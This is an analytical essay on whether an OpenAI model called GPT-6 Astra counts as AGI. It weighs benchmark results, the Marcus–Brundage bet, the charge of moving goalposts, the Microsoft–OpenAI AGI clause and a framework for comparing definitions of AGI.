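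Brockman also suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones, but it began the smartphone era. On this reading, nobody could test the claim in 2026, because it is a prediction about what people will say later. But "I do think we're there" and "AGI has arrived" are claims about the present, so test results can be evidence for or against them.

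The replies were mostly sceptical. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

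Walsh's standard is fairly hard to meet, because a system fails it if there is even one thing that any eight-year-old can do and the system cannot. If there are 10,000 such things, a system that manages 99.9 per cent of them still fails at ten. The standard suits a definition that requires a machine to match every human mental ability, but under a definition that requires only "most" tasks, those ten failures would not disqualify the system.

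Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a strong reply to Huang, but without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

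### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found no generally accepted test. For Astra itself, it could cite near-perfect play in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, with the harness that preserved the model's reasoning, and a range of other benchmark results:

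| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a text-command window | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |

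吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, concludes that Astra does best when the rules are clear and a computer can check the answer, and often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague. The scores fit that pattern but are weak evidence for it, because 41 per cent on one benchmark can't be compared directly with 98 per cent on another. A skilled office worker might score 50 per cent on AutomationBench, or 95. Huxiu's comparison is better because it keeps the kind of task the same. Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if half its attempts may fail, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed four times in five.

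For two famous proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by originating something that its designers cannot explain through its design. This test is awkward to apply to language models, because their designers can't trace in detail how a model produces even an ordinary sentence, so almost any output might pass if the test is read literally.

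Other tests had no result for Astra. On launch day, Marcus was still hoping to see whether it could make progress on ten tasks he had helped choose in 2024. The society's list of proposals also includes the coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes as entering a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee. Astra is software, so a tester would have to add a robot, and the robot might be the cause of a failure. Nilsson's employment test would require trials in a great many jobs.

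The society also warns against crediting Astra with what OpenAI's other models can do. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The discovery is good evidence of what OpenAI is developing, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

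A model's success on a test is much better evidence about a stronger model than about a weaker one. The older Turing-test results are therefore some evidence about Astra, since new models usually keep their predecessors' abilities.

Critics of a claim must also use evidence from the model it concerns. Huxiu cites an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Astra had been out for a week when the article appeared, so earlier models must have made most of those decisions.

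### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Miles Brundage, supplies the kind of test that Brockman and Huang left out. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress, and Marcus did not. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks fall into three groups.

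| Whom the tasks would suit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
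| The most capable people | Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays good enough for an Oscar; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Judges whom both men accept will decide, and they can take months and consult anyone. They may count a task that nobody has tried with AI if AI could do it at modest cost, meaning about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

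Both men agreed that a score of eight would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that a lower score would be evidence against it. It shouldn't be, because three of the tasks (the books, the screenplays and the scientific discovery) are beyond nearly everyone alive. A machine that did everything else on the list would score seven, one too few to win the bet. One reader commented under the original post that those three tasks verge on superintelligence.

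On 2 September 2026 Marcus (2026), one of the bettors, put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. That count looks too low by December. Several models now learn ARC-AGI-3's unseen games about as efficiently as people do, which is substantial progress towards the video-game task, although small grid games are simpler than most games on sale. AI can probably do the mathematics task too, since Claude has produced millions of lines of computer-checked proof for the Riemann hypothesis. To win the point, though, an AI has to translate 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, and somebody has to run that test. The Riemann proof does not seem to count as a great discovery under the bet, because a mathematician guided the work and the task allows little or no human involvement.

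Current models may well manage several of the easier tasks. This is hard to confirm because the tasks use words such as "reliably" and "bug-free", and one good summary of a novel doesn't show how often other summaries would contain invented scenes. AI has therefore plausibly met two or more of the ten, but the judges haven't ruled on any of them.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who think that AGI has arrived often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses Marcus of this. He helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which set a far higher standard.

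The dates support Marcus, since he and Brundage published the tasks ten months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared and almost two years before Astra. But he can fairly be faulted for treating completion of the tasks as a requirement for AGI, when it was meant to be strong evidence of it. He could have made his case with the easier standard in *A Definition of AGI*, which requires full marks on ten abilities, including long-term memory.

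Forrester had also published its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester says that Astra builds tools but learns only within a single session and collaborates unreliably. It still declares that AGI is here, because Astra meets the first of the four stages in its criteria. That stage was set in advance too, but it requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision, so it seems to be a lower standard than the definition, which requires autonomy across domains.

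Critics reply that machines have repeatedly passed tests without having the ability the tests were supposed to measure. 吴 recalls that Deep Blue's victory at chess, Watson's at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaGo's at Go led people to think that general intelligence was near. In an extreme case from 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. After such a result, it is sensible to stop using the test as evidence of general intelligence in machines.

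Critics who raise the standard after a machine passes a test may be evading the result or correcting a poor test. The machine's performance on other tasks helps to show which. Human chess champions can also hold a conversation and learn another game, but Deep Blue could do neither, so critics were right to conclude that chess was a poor test of general ability. If a machine passes a test and also does well at the other things the test was supposed to predict, a critic who still rejects the test should explain why.

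The correction can also turn into a refusal to accept any test. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad measure is worse than none, and compares using one to defining happiness as the number of smiles a day. That's a fair warning about single benchmarks, but someone who rejects every measure can't be shown to be wrong, and has no better grounds for denying that AGI has arrived than Huang had for claiming it.

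Stating the terms beforehand makes it easier to change one's mind. After an argument he started on social media in March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. ARC Prize also did not change its criteria after the fact, because it gave its warning about full marks when it launched ARC-AGI-3.

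### A definition with money resting on it

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. This test is hard to apply because "capable of generating" requires a forecast, and profit depends on market conditions as well as the system's abilities. A program that could only design medicines might earn $100 billion from a few of them. If three companies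 sold equally able general systems, competition might push prices so low that none of them ever earned that much.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain because it would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified such a declaration. Unless the contract defined AGI, however, the experts would have had to choose a definition themselves, and their choice could have decided the outcome.

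Huxiu reports that by September 2026 a fixed term had replaced the trigger, so a panel was no longer needed. Brockman's statement deserves less weight as a result. Under the 2025 terms, outside experts would have reviewed a formal declaration, and OpenAI would have risked a public rejection. When he welcomed journalists to the AGI era, the company no longer faced that risk.

Financial markets offer another test with money behind it. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, the effect should show up in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A standard formula in economics is

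r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how strongly people prefer consuming now rather than later, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year raises the real interest rate from 3 to 11 per cent.

A jump like that would be easy to notice, so its absence is evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, though they could be mistaken. It is only weak evidence about whether Astra is AGI, because a very capable system might be adopted too slowly to raise growth much for years. The test is therefore more useful for judging claims that AI is transformative than claims about what a system can do.

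### A framework for judging the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a way to compare definitions of AGI instead of adding another. The framework is for people who must use someone else's definition, such as officials writing a law. It uses five criteria to score how well each definition could settle a public dispute. The scores are ordinal, so they rank the definitions without measuring how far apart they are.

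A definition scores poorly as a public standard if its assumptions are unstated. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, does not answer Johnson's questions. Aguilera Briones does not claim that the scoring is neutral, since the criteria reflect a view of what public decisions need. The aim is to assess every definition by the same published procedure, so that others can object to it.

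The framework was tried out on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The verdict depended on what each family of definitions counts as an achievement:

| What the definition counts | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place in a classification of capabilities | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
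| Efficiency of learning | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is too confused | Refuses to say yes or no |

The only "yes" comes from definitions that count the thing the claim is about. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, and one of the "no" answers relies on an outdated result. Aguilera Briones cites a best contest score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence about learning, but leading models now score close to the maximum on all three versions. The answer for learning might still be "no" because the games have fixed rules, but a low score could no longer be the reason.

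The framework also has a governance audit, which asks who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies a pass, who outside can verify it and who may revise the standard. Technical comparisons usually leave these questions out. They are easy to apply to the cases above:

| Audit question | AGI clause, October 2025 | Marcus–Brundage tasks | Forrester's first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
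| Author | OpenAI and Microsoft | Marcus and Brundage | Forrester |
| Interest | OpenAI gained from a yes, Microsoft from a no | The bettors' reputations, on opposite sides | Forrester sells advice about AI |
| Certification | OpenAI declares | Judges both men accept | Forrester |
| Outside verification | Expert panel | Judges may consult anyone | None named |
| Revision | Both companies, which dropped it | Both men, who clarified the mathematics task | Forrester |

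A fourth column for Huang's statement would be mostly blank, because he gave no standard to certify or revise. The bet does well in the audit because the bettors wanted opposite verdicts and had to agree on the wording. But a test can do well in the audit without being valid. For example, two opponents could agree on fair judges for a chess match and still learn nothing about general intelligence.

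Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so the individual scores are one scholar's judgement until independent people apply the framework and compare their scores, which Aguilera Briones says is still needed. The explanation of why the dispute persists has more support. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term such as "art" that both describes and praises, so competent users keep disagreeing even when they know the same facts. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as AGI.

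If people are measuring different things, they can go on disagreeing however able the machine becomes. This undermines an argument in Huxiu that real AGI would end the debate, and that the disagreement over Astra therefore proves AGI has not arrived. A government that waits for agreement may wait indefinitely, and one that copies a company's definition into law lets the company influence when the law applies. Aguilera Briones wants public bodies to be able to challenge and revise such definitions themselves, and calls this ability "definitional sovereignty".
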